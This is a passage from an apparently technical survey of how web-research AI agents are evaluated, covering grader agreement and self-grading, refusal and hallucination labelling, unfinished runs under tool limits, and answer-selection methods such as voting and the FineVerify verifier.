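| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 740 | 21.87% | 99.32% | 3 | 20 |
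| GLM-4.7 | 706 | 20.86% | 98.85% | 28 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 696 | 20.57% | 98.79% | 34 | 7 |

Agreement was above 98.7% for every grader, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.80 points. Aji and colleagues conclude that self-grading introduces negligible bias when the reference answers are short and unambiguous.

This is good evidence that the graders were consistent, but it only compares models with one another. All four could agree and still be wrong, for example if they rejected a correct answer because they didn't recognise a Thai nickname.

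The agreement percentages are also high partly because the self-grading rejected most answers. A program that rejected every answer would have agreed with it 78.6% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking overturned 0.3% of the original rejections and 4.7% of the acceptances, so most of the disagreement was over answers that had counted toward the score.

The graders agreed closely even after allowing for the base rate. The correlation between Kimi K2 Thinking's grades and self-grading works out to about 0.96, well above any grader's correlation with people on EvoBrowseComp. One reason may be that HyperBrowseComp's agents had to put their answer on a line labelled "Exact Answer", which makes it easy to extract. Another possible reason is that models share mistakes that people would catch.

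Gemini 3.7 Flash is a weaker test of self-grading than the other two graders because it was also one of the agents, so for two of the eight combinations it was grading its own answers a second time. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking had no answers of their own in the set, and both were slightly stricter than the self-graders. Models may be a little lenient towards their own answers, or these two graders may simply be strict. GLM-4.7 disagreed with the self-graders on 39 answers and Kimi K2 Thinking on 41, so a person could find out which explanation is right by reading a few dozen answers.

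GPT-4o rejected 15.0% of its own correct answers to the legal questions, which is some evidence against strong favouritism. A direct test would need human labels to compare how one grader treats its own answers with how it treats those of other models.

Even if no model favours itself, part of the gap between two self-graded agents may come from their graders, because different graders can have different error rates. Aji and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust, but totals pooled over eight combinations cannot establish this. GPT-5.6 Sol with an external search tool beat Gemini 3.1 Pro with its built-in search by 113 correct answers to 108. If the changes in verdict fell mainly on one of them, the order could reverse with little change in the pooled accuracy.

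### Newer graders and thinking modes

Wang and colleagues' comparison also tests whether a newer model makes a better grader. GPT-4.1, from 2025, is the oldest model in the nine set-ups. Four of the other models ran with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The last column assumes, as before, that 27% of the answers were correct.

| Grader | Correlation with people | Estimated disagreements in 800 |
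|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-Chat | 0.864 | 43 |
| GLM-5-Think | 0.847 | 48 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Think | 0.843 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 0.828 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 0.824 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Chat | 0.812 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.803 | 62 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Chat | 0.730 | 85 |

GPT-4.1 came fourth, ahead of five newer set-ups. Most of the gaps are too small to matter, because each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. But Kimi-K2.6-Chat (Kimi K2.6 without thinking) is clearly a worse grader than the older GPT-4.1, with about 30 more disagreements in 800 answers. It is still a capable research agent, and answered 31.0% of the English questions correctly.

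Thinking helped Kimi K2.6 most, raising its correlation by 0.113. It helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly and made GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly worse, though these three small changes could all be chance. If thinking does make a grader worse, it may be because the grader has more room to work on the question itself, which the prompt forbids. *Task Matters* similarly warned that stronger models may rely more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

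A model's age and its skill as an agent are therefore poor predictors of how well it grades. Comparing two short answers requires little knowledge but depends on following the prompt closely, and a new release may improve a model's knowledge without improving how well it follows prompts. The nine results also come from one prompt and one set of questions, so a different prompt could change the ranking.

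Wang and colleagues chose GLM-5-Chat as their grader because it had the highest correlation, 0.864. This is a better reason than its release date, but the highest of nine close results is usually partly due to luck, so its correlation on new answers would probably be a little lower. GLM-5 was also one of the 12 agents that GLM-5-Chat graded, and it came fourth in English.

### Keeping or replacing a grader

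Some research teams grade new agents with an older model. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o to grade six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both released in 2026. They set the grader's temperature to zero, which removes most of the random variation from its output.

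Other studies grade answers with the same model that runs the agent, as Aji and colleagues did, or with another model from the same maker. Zhao and colleagues used gpt-5.4-mini to grade answers from Gemini 3 Flash and from GPT-5-mini, an older model from the same maker as the grader.

The main advantage of keeping an old grader is that scores from different months stay comparable. If its error rates do not change, an agent's score rises by $J$ times the real improvement. But the error rates can change even with the same grader, because agents change how they write. GPT-4o penalised legal answers that were more specific than the reference answer. If newer research agents also add more detail, an old grader could reject more of their correct answers and understate their progress.

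Using the same grader for every agent doesn't make small differences reliable either. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' results, Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68.6%, a gap of five answers out of 830. The gap could arise if the grader, GPT-4o, marked a few more correct answers wrong for one agent than for the other. To limit this problem, the researchers separately measure which documents each agent found. That measure relies on human annotations of the documents, so GPT-4o's errors don't affect it.

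Replacing a grader can change an agent's score even when the agent has not changed. With the error rates from the earlier table, an agent with a true accuracy of 90% scores 85.7%. If a new grader has a false negative rate of 1% instead of 5% and the same false positive rate, the score rises to 89.3%. Someone comparing the two published scores might credit the agent for the 3.6-point gain. For an agent with a true accuracy of 3%, the same replacement would add only about 0.1 points.

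When re-grading the same saved HyperBrowseComp answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 740 and Kimi K2 Thinking accepted 696, a difference of 1.3 points. The agents that produced those answers were right only about a fifth of the time. If the graders overturned acceptances and rejections at the same rates for an agent that its own model scored at 90%, Gemini would give it about 89.7% and Kimi about 85.8%. The gap might be smaller, because correct answers to easier questions may be more clear-cut. Still, the limit of 0.80 points applies to low scores and shouldn't be assumed to hold on benchmarks where the best agents exceed 90%.

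A team can switch to a better grader without losing comparability with earlier scores if it saves every agent's full answers, grades them all again with the new grader, and publishes the old and new scores side by side. Regrading uses far fewer tokens than running the agents again because it requires only one short model call per answer. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 929 million tokens to attempt HyperBrowseComp's 423 questions with the external search tool.

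## How refusals and unfinished runs are labelled

Some runs end without an answer for the grader to compare with the reference. An agent asked to name a bridge may write that it could not find it, or its run may crash before it writes anything. The common grading prompt has only two verdicts, so both cases normally get the same "no" as a confident answer that names the wrong bridge. The difference matters to the person who asked, who would know to look elsewhere after a refusal but might copy a wrong name straight into their work.

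### Two labels or three

A benchmark that labels each response either correct or incorrect measures how often an agent is right. That is enough to compare what agents can find, but it rewards guessing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, discusses an argument by Kalai and colleagues that a guess never scores worse than a refusal under this kind of grading. An agent with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by refusing.

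SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of short factual questions, labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Counting refusals separately from wrong answers can change which of two models looks better. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to refuse when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. On questions that did have an answer, this model was right 57.2% of the time and refused 20.4% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model without this training, was right 62.4% of the time and refused 12.7%. If refusals were counted as wrong answers, Qwen would lead by about five points. But the two models were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted (71.9% for the smaller model and 71.5% for Qwen). The smaller model also gave slightly fewer wrong answers, 22.4% of all replies against 24.9%, so someone who would rather have no answer than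 a wrong one might reasonably prefer it.

Aji and colleagues gave people 30 questions from the HyperBrowseComp benchmark and let them give up after an hour. The participants answered 15 correctly and 11 wrongly, and gave up on four. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13 of the same questions correctly, but its replies were graded only as correct or incorrect, so the grades don't show how many of the other 17 were refusals.

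A team that saved the final answers that the grader extracted can recover part of this information by counting the entries marked "None". That count would still mix refusals with shortlists, empty replies and runs that stopped halfway.

Artificial Analysis reports two figures for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. One is accuracy and the other is a hallucination rate, the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers. With $c$ correct answers, $w$ wrong answers and $r$ refusals,

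$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+w+r}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+r}.$$

Either figure can mislead without the other. The hallucination rate is the share of cases in which a model answers wrongly instead of refusing, out of all the cases where it fails to give the right answer. A program that refuses every question has a rate of zero. An agent that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and five wrongly has a rate of 100%, because it never refused. The chance that an answer is wrong is a separate measure, $w/(c+w)$, where $c$ and $w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. For that agent it is 5%.

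### Four ways to mislabel a reply

With a third label for refusals, the grader must also decide whether the agent gave an answer, and it can get this wrong. Suppose the reference answer is again "Halsvik Bridge, 412 metres", and an agent replies, "I couldn't identify the bridge. One obituary mentions a span of 388 metres, but nothing connects it to this question." This is a refusal, but a grader could extract "388 metres" as the answer and label the reply wrong. The mistake doesn't affect accuracy, since neither label earns credit, but it overstates how often the agent gives wrong answers.

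A more damaging mistake is to accept a refusal as correct. An agent might write, "Halsvik Bridge and Nordsund Bridge both fit most of the clues. I couldn't rule either out, so I am leaving the question unanswered." If the grader extracts the name that matches the reference answer instead of writing "None", it produces a false positive, which raises accuracy under either scheme. In training, a similar error could reward an agent for sending empty replies.

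Hedged answers cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent replies, "I was unable to confirm every detail. The best match is Halsvik Bridge, with a main span of 412 metres." The agent has committed to the correct answer, but a grader that treats any admission of doubt as a refusal would label it "not attempted" and lower the agent's accuracy. If the agent had named Nordsund Bridge instead, the same mistake would hide a wrong answer. An agent that began every reply by admitting doubt could then appear more cautious than it is.

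A model may note in its reasoning that a question lacks essential information and still answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such questions. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, noticed the gap in 45.3% of cases but refused to answer in only 18.6%. A grader that counted every such remark in the reasoning as a refusal would have more than doubled the measured refusal rate. When Gu and colleagues graded replies during training, they showed the judge only the last two paragraphs of the final answer. A research agent's log contains far more passing doubts than a short piece of reasoning, so the same precaution seems sensible there.

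The fourth kind of mislabelling involves runs that stop early. A run might end with "Of the remaining candidates, the best match is Halsvik Bridge, whose main span is". The agent neither gave a complete answer nor decided to refuse. If the grader labels this run "wrong", a software fault can look like a factual error. If the grader labels it "refusal", the agent gets credit for caution it never showed. A separate label for unfinished runs avoids both mistakes. The program that runs the agent can usually assign this label without a grader, because it can detect whether the run ended normally.

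People's answers can be mislabelled too. For EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues gave six people up to two hours per question. Two experts checked the answers, and a participant whose answer was wrong kept working. If the question was still unsolved after two hours, it counted as "gave up". The paper reports that people solved 22% of the questions and gave up on 78%. Wrong answers have no category of their own, so readers can't use these figures to compare how often people and agents answer wrongly. The participants also had an advantage over the agents because they could try again after a wrong answer.

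### What the errors do to the scores

Suppose an agent gives 100 replies, of which 50 are correct, 20 are wrong and 30 are refusals. The table shows the scores with the right labels and with two kinds of grading error.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refusals | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 refusals labelled wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
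| 5 refusals labelled correct | 55 | 20 | 25 | 55% | 44% |
| Both errors | 55 | 30 | 15 | 55% | 67% |

Labelling ten refusals as wrong raises the hallucination rate by 20 points but leaves accuracy unchanged, so a team that checks only accuracy would not notice. Labelling five refusals as correct raises accuracy by five points and also raises the hallucination rate, because the 20 wrong answers now make up a larger share of the non-correct replies.

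Mistaking hedged wrong answers for refusals, by contrast, lowers the hallucination rate. If the grader does this with five of the 20 wrong answers, the rate falls from 40% to 30%. Two agents that make the same number of mistakes could therefore get quite different rates if one hedges more.

Scores that penalise wrong answers are even more sensitive to how refusals are labelled. One scoring rule that Moon tested gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus three for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. With the right labels, the agent in the table would average −0.10 points per question. If the grader labelled ten of its refusals as wrong answers, the average would drop to −0.40.

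All 12 of Moon's main models scored below zero under this rule, with averages from −1.08 to −0.23, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Accuracy alone could not have shown this, but the result depends on recognising refusals correctly. For one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, two versions of the score differed by 0.309 points per question, and the method of recognising refusals accounted for 0.273 of that.

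### How well models detect refusals

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that together include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each reply was a refusal, and its verdicts were right for 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Part of the difficulty may lie in their definition of refusal, which covers replies that express uncertainty, add caveats, or answer only part of the question, even in detail. That suits a benchmark about unanswerable questions, where a caveat may be what the user needs. On a research benchmark, where every question should have an answer, "Halsvik Bridge, though I couldn't confirm the opening date" could count as a refusal under the same definition. A reader would have to check that two studies treat hedged answers the same way before comparing their refusal rates.

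Gu and colleagues report better detection. Five annotators labelled 300 random replies, and the judge model correctly classified 96.33% of them, all but 11, as refusals or non-refusals. On another 300 replies, the judge was right 95.67% of the time about whether the model had identified the missing information. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because its prompt for detecting refusals includes a label saying whether the question should be refused. A judge could rely on that label in unclear cases. The label wouldn't help on a research benchmark, where it would be the same for every question.

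Even a detector with 96% accuracy can distort a hallucination rate considerably. Suppose it made four mistakes on the 100 replies from the table. The rate would be 48% if all four were refusals labelled as wrong answers, and 32% if all four were wrong answers labelled as refusals. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel, so the usual distortion would be smaller, but a difference of a few points between two agents would still mean little.

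The most thorough of these checks is Moon's. The main grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used a version of the SimpleQA prompt with its three labels. Moon compared the grader's labels with those of another model, gpt-oss-20b, and of a simple program. The program counts a reply as a refusal if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know", and otherwise checks it against a list of accepted answers. On about 3,300 replies, the two models agreed 97.5% of the time on which ones were refusals. The program agreed with the main grader on 93.8%.

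The three differed more clearly in how often they agreed with people. Moon labelled 240 random replies without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had judged them, and used a Claude model as a second rater. The main grader matched the final labels on 97.1% of the replies, gpt-oss-20b on 95.4% and the program on only 83.8%. These percentages cover all three labels, so some of the program's errors came from missing correct answers that were worded differently.

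A first-sentence rule would miss an agent that spends a paragraph describing three bridges before saying it can't choose, and it could mistake the hedged Halsvik reply for a refusal. Replacing the main grader with the program changed the outcome of two of Moon's planned tests.

The program was still useful for finding replies that a person should read. Moon also labelled 60 replies on which the program and the main grader had disagreed. The main grader was right about 52 of them, the program about six, and neither about the other two. The main grader was therefore wrong about 13% of these replies, compared with 3% of the random ones, so a person who started with the disagreements would find more than four times as many errors per reply checked. A random sample is still necessary to find replies that both methods mislabel in the same way.

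Developers can also make refusals easier to detect by asking for them in a fixed form. Liang and colleagues had their model put either an answer or "I don't know" in a marked box, so that a program could recognise a refusal without any judgement. A refusal worded differently, such as "cannot be determined", could then count as a wrong answer.

A fixed reply format can also change how often a model refuses. When Moon added one line to the prompt under the minus-three rule, telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average refusal rate rose from 20% to 91%. Moon's main models have only three to eight billion parameters, and a strong research agent might react much less. Still, a team that adds such a line to make grading easier should check whether its agent has started to refuse questions it used to answer.

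All of these checks used replies from models that answered without searching the web, so they don't show how often graders mislabel research agents' refusals. Such errors may well be more common with agents, because an agent that has searched for an hour usually has partial findings to report, and a refusal inside three pages of findings is harder to recognise than a plain "I don't know".

### Crashes, time limits and tool limits

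Whether unfinished runs are counted as wrong or left out can change a score by several points, even when the grader makes no mistakes. In one HyperBrowseComp set-up, Aji and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash in OWL, a system in which several copies of a model divide up the research. Of the 423 runs, 93 ended without a usable result. The system answered 75 questions correctly, which is 17.73% of all questions but 22.73% of the 330 completed runs. Aji and colleagues used the lower figure as the main score, in line with earlier work.

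Most of these runs failed because they reached a limit. In 51 of them a single step took too long, in 28 the system used up its budget of 250 model calls, and four reached the overall limit of 40 minutes. The other ten ended in processing or runtime errors. An agent that wastes its time has failed at part of the task, whereas a fault in the surrounding software reveals little about the agent. The limit of 250 model calls falls between these cases, because the printed task instructions include the 40-minute limit and a budget of 50 tool calls but not the budget for model calls, so an agent can hardly plan around it.

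The score on completed runs probably overestimates what OWL could do without failures. Hard questions tend to take longer, so they are more likely to reach a limit and be excluded from the calculation. If the 93 questions with unfinished runs were harder than average, finishing those runs would have produced a score between 17.73% and 22.73%.

OWL's failed runs can't plausibly explain why the same model did better with Google's built-in search, where it answered 134 questions correctly (31.68%). To match that, OWL would have needed 59 correct answers from the 93 failed runs, a success rate of 63%, but it managed less than 23% on the runs it completed. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the set-up with built-in search could retry a question up to three times after an execution error, while OWL had no automatic retry.

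Tool limits had a larger effect on EvoBrowseComp, where Wang and colleagues allowed each agent 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek's V4 models scored below the older V3.2, and the researchers found that many of the V4 runs had exceeded the limit. They then tested V4-Flash at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the English results, and its last column shows the highest possible accuracy among runs within the limit, assuming that every run over the limit failed.

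| Agent | Accuracy | Runs over the limit | Highest possible accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no thinking | 27.2% | 51.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, high effort | 34.5% | 38.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort | 16.5% | 75.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 26.2% | 61% |

At maximum effort, V4-Flash has the lowest accuracy in the table, 16.5%, but could have the highest among runs that stayed within the 40-call limit. Only a quarter of its runs did, probably on the easier questions, so a high score on those runs wouldn't show that it is the best agent. The 16.5% is also a poor guide to what it could find with a larger budget, because it averaged about 37 calls per question, close to the limit, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 23.

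The limit doesn't explain every difference in accuracy. On the Chinese questions, V4-Flash exceeded it more often at high effort than with no thinking (54.5% of runs against 47.5%) but was more accurate (24.8% against 20.0%). Wang and colleagues treat the overruns as a sign of inefficient reasoning. That is fair if users also face a fixed budget, but the ranking might be different for a user willing to pay for 100 calls.

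Some set-ups, such as *LiveBrowseComp*'s, avoid unfinished runs by demanding an answer when the agent reaches its limit. In the HyperBrowseComp set-ups with built-in search or the external search tool, Aji and colleagues stopped an agent after 25 research steps and told it to give its "best final answer now" from what it had already gathered. This gives credit to an agent that had found the answer but was still checking it, but it also turns some unfinished runs into guesses. Demanding an answer cannot lower two-label accuracy, since an unfinished run would have scored nothing. It would raise the hallucination rate, because the agent would give wrong answers that it might never have offered unprompted. A team that wants to measure refusals should state in the final instruction that the agent may decline to answer.

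Whichever treatment a team chooses, readers need the counts behind the score. Aji and colleagues recommend publishing, for every model and set-up, how many questions the agent attempted, how many runs the team scored, left unscored or retried, and how many failed permanently. For OWL, readers need to know that there were 75 correct answers, 255 completed runs without a correct answer and 93 failures. They can then calculate the score with failures included (17.73%) or excluded (22.73%). Splitting the 255 into wrong answers and refusals would also let them calculate a hallucination rate.

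## Checking several candidate answers and choosing one

A research agent often gives different answers to the same question on different runs. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) ran the open-weight model GLM-4.5 up to 32 times on each of 100 BrowseComp questions. A single run was correct 16% of the time, but for 67% of the questions at least one of the 32 runs was correct. Picking the correct answer whenever there was one would have raised accuracy to 67% without changing the model. Without a reference answer, the system has to choose by a vote among the runs or with a verifier.

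### Why checking can take less searching

A verifier given the name "Harald Lunde" can search for it together with "chess" or "Chile", whereas the agent had only descriptions to search for. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification and gives BrowseComp as one example.

Zeng and colleagues counted the tool calls models used to find answers and to check them. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. The table also covers two other models, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and the text-only questions in GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

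| Model | BrowseComp: find / check | Chinese BrowseComp: find / check | GAIA: find / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

The reduction is large on the hard questions and close to zero on the easy ones. But these are only counts, and a verifier that stopped after two conditions would also have low counts.

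For some questions, checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. If the question is how long the main span of Halsvik Bridge is, the candidate "412 metres" gives a verifier nothing useful to search for, so it has to look up the bridge, just as the agent did. Zeng and colleagues found that questions in xbench-DeepSearch, another Chinese benchmark, were often like this. A verifier raised GLM-4.5's score there only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

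Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also notes that work done in advance can make checking easier, with a grader's answer key as the extreme case.

### Voting and choosing by score

Suppose $N$ runs return the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and each answer has a score $s_i$ for how likely it is to be correct. Majority voting ignores the scores and picks the most frequent answer:

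$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if run $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N ignores the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest single score:

$$\hat a = a_k, \qquad k = \arg\max_i s_i.$$

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the runs that agree:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Suppose three of five runs answer "Vik", with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and two answer "Lunde", with 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks Vik by three to two. Best-of-N picks Lunde, and so does weighted voting, by a total score of 1.7 to 1.6. If only the run that scored 0.9 had answered "Lunde", weighted voting would pick Vik, while best-of-N would still pick Lunde. But best-of-N fails whenever a wrong answer gets the highest score, whereas in weighted voting the other runs can outvote it. Both kinds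 of voting also require matching different forms of the same answer, such as "H. Lunde" and "Harald Lunde".

The scores can come from a verifier or from the agent's own stated confidence. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compared these methods on 150 BrowseComp questions, with eight runs per question and stated confidence as the score. They also tested choosing the run with the fewest tool calls, and three methods in which a model writes a final answer. In the first, the model reads the eight answers. In the second, it reads summaries of the eight runs. In the third, their own method, AggAgent, it reads passages that it looks up in the full logs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

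| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 27.4 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Majority voting | 32.7 | 47.3 | 60.7 |
| Fewest tool calls | 41.3 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
| Weighted voting | 50.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Best-of-N | 51.3 | 58.7 | 70.7 |
| Model reads the answers | 53.3 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| Model reads summaries | 55.3 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| AggAgent | 56.0 | 62.7 | 71.3 |

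Majority voting does worst, behind even the crude rule about tool calls. AggAgent does best, but for each of the three models it leads the next best method by only one question out of 150.

Stated confidence works well here despite the large calibration errors that Chen and colleagues found, because best-of-N only requires correct answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that claims 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, yet choosing its most confident answer would always select a correct one if there is one. Lee and colleagues found that stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers well on BrowseComp and less well on some other benchmarks, where choosing by confidence also helped less.

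Majority voting fails when correct answers are in the minority, which is common on hard search questions. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows the same pattern on arithmetic. On Countdown, a number puzzle, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a verifier. Where most of the sampled solutions were correct, however, voting was right 99.1% of the time and the verifier 99.5%. On a set of school word problems where most solutions were also correct, the verifier did worse than voting (92.7% against 99.7%), which shows that a verifier can also overturn a correct majority.

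### More runs or more checks

After running an agent eight times, a team can either run it more times or check the answers it already has. Zeng and colleagues compared these options on their 100 BrowseComp questions. Majority voting over eight runs of GLM-4.5 gave 35.7% accuracy. Voting over 32 runs raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 more tool calls per question. Adding a verifier to the original eight runs and using weighted voting gave 45%, with only about 100 more calls per question.

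K2 started with lower accuracy but showed the same pattern. About 370 extra search calls raised its accuracy from around 10% to 15.2%, and about 77 verifier calls raised it to 18%.

The small number of calls per check explains only part of this result. The 24 extra runs of GLM-4.5 took about 23 calls each and the eight checks took about 12 or 13 each, a ratio of about two to one. The ratio in the first table is four to one, probably because its 75.3 calls come from longer runs. Voting also made poor use of the extra runs. They must have produced many new correct answers, but a correct answer that appears in three of 32 runs still loses to a wrong one that appears in five. The gap between 40.8% and 45% is only about four of the 100 questions, so the reduction in calls is better established than the gain in accuracy.

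Their verifier was GLM-4.5 itself with a different prompt. It listed the conditions in the question, searched for evidence on each, and reported the share it had confirmed. Checking each candidate several times and averaging the scores sometimes helped further. For K2 on the Chinese questions, this raised best-of-8 accuracy from 31% to 36%, presumably because one careless check then had less effect on the score. GLM-4.5 reached 54% on BrowseComp with longer runs, 32 runs per question, and more checking.

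Newer models have since outscored all of these systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% in August 2026 tests by OpenRouter, a service that offers developers models from many companies. When a single run is right nine times out of ten, most runs will agree on the correct answer to most questions, so voting should do well without a verifier. A verifier could then help mainly on the few questions where most runs fail.

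### FineVerify, step by step

The verifier that Zeng and colleagues used generated a new list of conditions for each candidate, so two candidates could be tested against different conditions. FineVerify, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, fixes the list first and tests every candidate against it. It needs no training and no access to the agent's search log.

For the question about the bridge engineer, the model splits the question into four statements about an unknown person X, such as "X published a collection of chess problems", before any candidate answer exists. Under its prompt, the model may not answer the question or add its own conditions. Real BrowseComp-Plus questions are longer and produce about 13 statements each.

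Mistakes at this stage would affect every candidate, but they seem rare. Zhao and colleagues read 30 lists from each of two models and found one error among the 60 lists. One model had split a condition about being nominated twice for an award into two separate statements, which changed what the condition required.

The agent then makes its first run and proposes Einar Vik. The verifier searches for evidence on each statement and marks it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". It may use the agent's explanation to think of search terms, but not as evidence, and it must not rely on its own memory. Search results show only the start of each document, so on BrowseComp-Plus the verifier must open a promising document in full before marking a statement "not found". If the agent refused to answer, the verifier marks every statement "not found" without searching.

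The score is the average of the marks. With $m$ statements and marks $j_1, \dots, j_m$,

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \phi(j_i),$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two marks.

| Statement | Einar Vik | Harald Lunde |
|---|---|---|
| Designed a suspension bridge that opened in the 1930s | supported | supported |
| Taught at a technical college in Chile | supported | supported |
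| Published a collection of chess problems | not found | supported |
| Had a brother who rowed at the Olympics | supported | supported |
| **Score** | **0.75** | **1.00** |

Vik scores 0.75, so FineVerify keeps him as the best candidate so far and starts another run. That run proposes Lunde, who scores 1.00. If it had proposed Vik again, FineVerify would have reused his saved marks. FineVerify stops as soon as a candidate gets a perfect score, so it skips the last two runs in its budget of four. If no candidate reaches 1.00, it returns the one with the highest score.

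Vik's third mark is "not found" because the chess book by a schoolteacher of the same name doesn't prove that the engineer never wrote one. Few web pages record what a person did not do. In a small sample that Zhao and colleagues checked by hand, only about 4% or 5% of the marks for wrong candidates were "contradicted", so a verifier that rejected candidates only for a "contradicted" mark would reject almost none of them.

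The value given to "not found" therefore matters a lot. If it counted as support, Vik would score 1.00, and the search would end before the agent proposed Lunde. When Zhao and colleagues tried this rule on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with four runs fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, one point above the 49.5% of a single run. In a sample they checked by hand, GPT-5-mini had marked 95% of the statements "supported" for five correct candidates and 43% for five wrong ones. Counting "not found" as support raises these shares to 100% and 95%, which leaves little difference between correct and wrong candidates.

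Giving "not found" half a mark made almost no difference (61.0%). The strict rule also penalises a correct candidate whose evidence is hard to reach. If the only record of Lunde's chess book were in an unscanned library catalogue, he would tie with Vik at 0.75, and FineVerify would return Vik because he came first.

### How much FineVerify gained

The next table compares the methods on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Every method except the single run used the same four runs. "One overall score" is a verifier modelled on Zeng and colleagues' verifier. The cost is for GPT-5-mini, in dollars per question.

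| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 49.5% | 60.5% | 0.09 |
| Majority voting | 49.5% | 62.5% | 0.34 |
| Weighted voting | 57.5% | 64.0% | 0.34 |
| Best-of-N | 59.5% | 63.5% | 0.34 |
| Model reads the answers | 59.5% | 66.5% | 0.39 |
| One overall score | 58.0% | 63.0% | 0.43 |
| FineVerify | 60.5% | 66.5% | 0.44 |

FineVerify's 11-point gain over a single run is substantial, but its gain over best-of-N, which needs no verifier, is one point, or two questions out of 200. The 95% confidence intervals are 53.5% to 67.0% for FineVerify and 52.5% to 66.0% for best-of-N, so the one-point difference could easily be luck. Across all four benchmarks in the study, FineVerify led the next best method by 1.1 points with GPT-5-mini and by 0.1 points, or one question out of 564, with Gemini 3 Flash.

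The researchers corrected ten of the 200 questions after FineVerify flagged possible errors in them, which could have favoured their method. They therefore repeated the comparison on 150 questions they had not corrected. FineVerify scored 64.0%, against 53.3% for a single run. The verifier with one overall score reached 63.3%, again one question behind FineVerify.

FineVerify's advantage grows with more runs. With GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose to 67.5% with 12 runs, higher than that of the larger GPT-5, and to 70.0% with 16. Accuracy stayed nearly flat with majority voting, and it levelled off or rose slowly with methods that rely on one score per candidate. A larger pool of candidates contains more correct answers but also more wrong ones that look good, so the quality of the scores matters more.

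FineVerify cost about 30% more than best-of-N on BrowseComp-Plus because it had to check 13 statements per candidate. The other benchmarks have only three or four statements per question, and many searches end early. On GAIA's search questions, FineVerify cost $0.24 per question, less than the $0.28 it cost just to make all four runs.

### When a correct candidate is present

Accuracy mixes two things, namely whether any run found the answer and whether the method then chose it. Zhao and colleagues separated them by measuring selection accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly among those with at least one correct candidate. If $c$ is the share of questions that have a correct candidate,

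$$\text{accuracy} = c \times \text{selection accuracy}.$$

These are the selection accuracies for GPT-5-mini with four runs.

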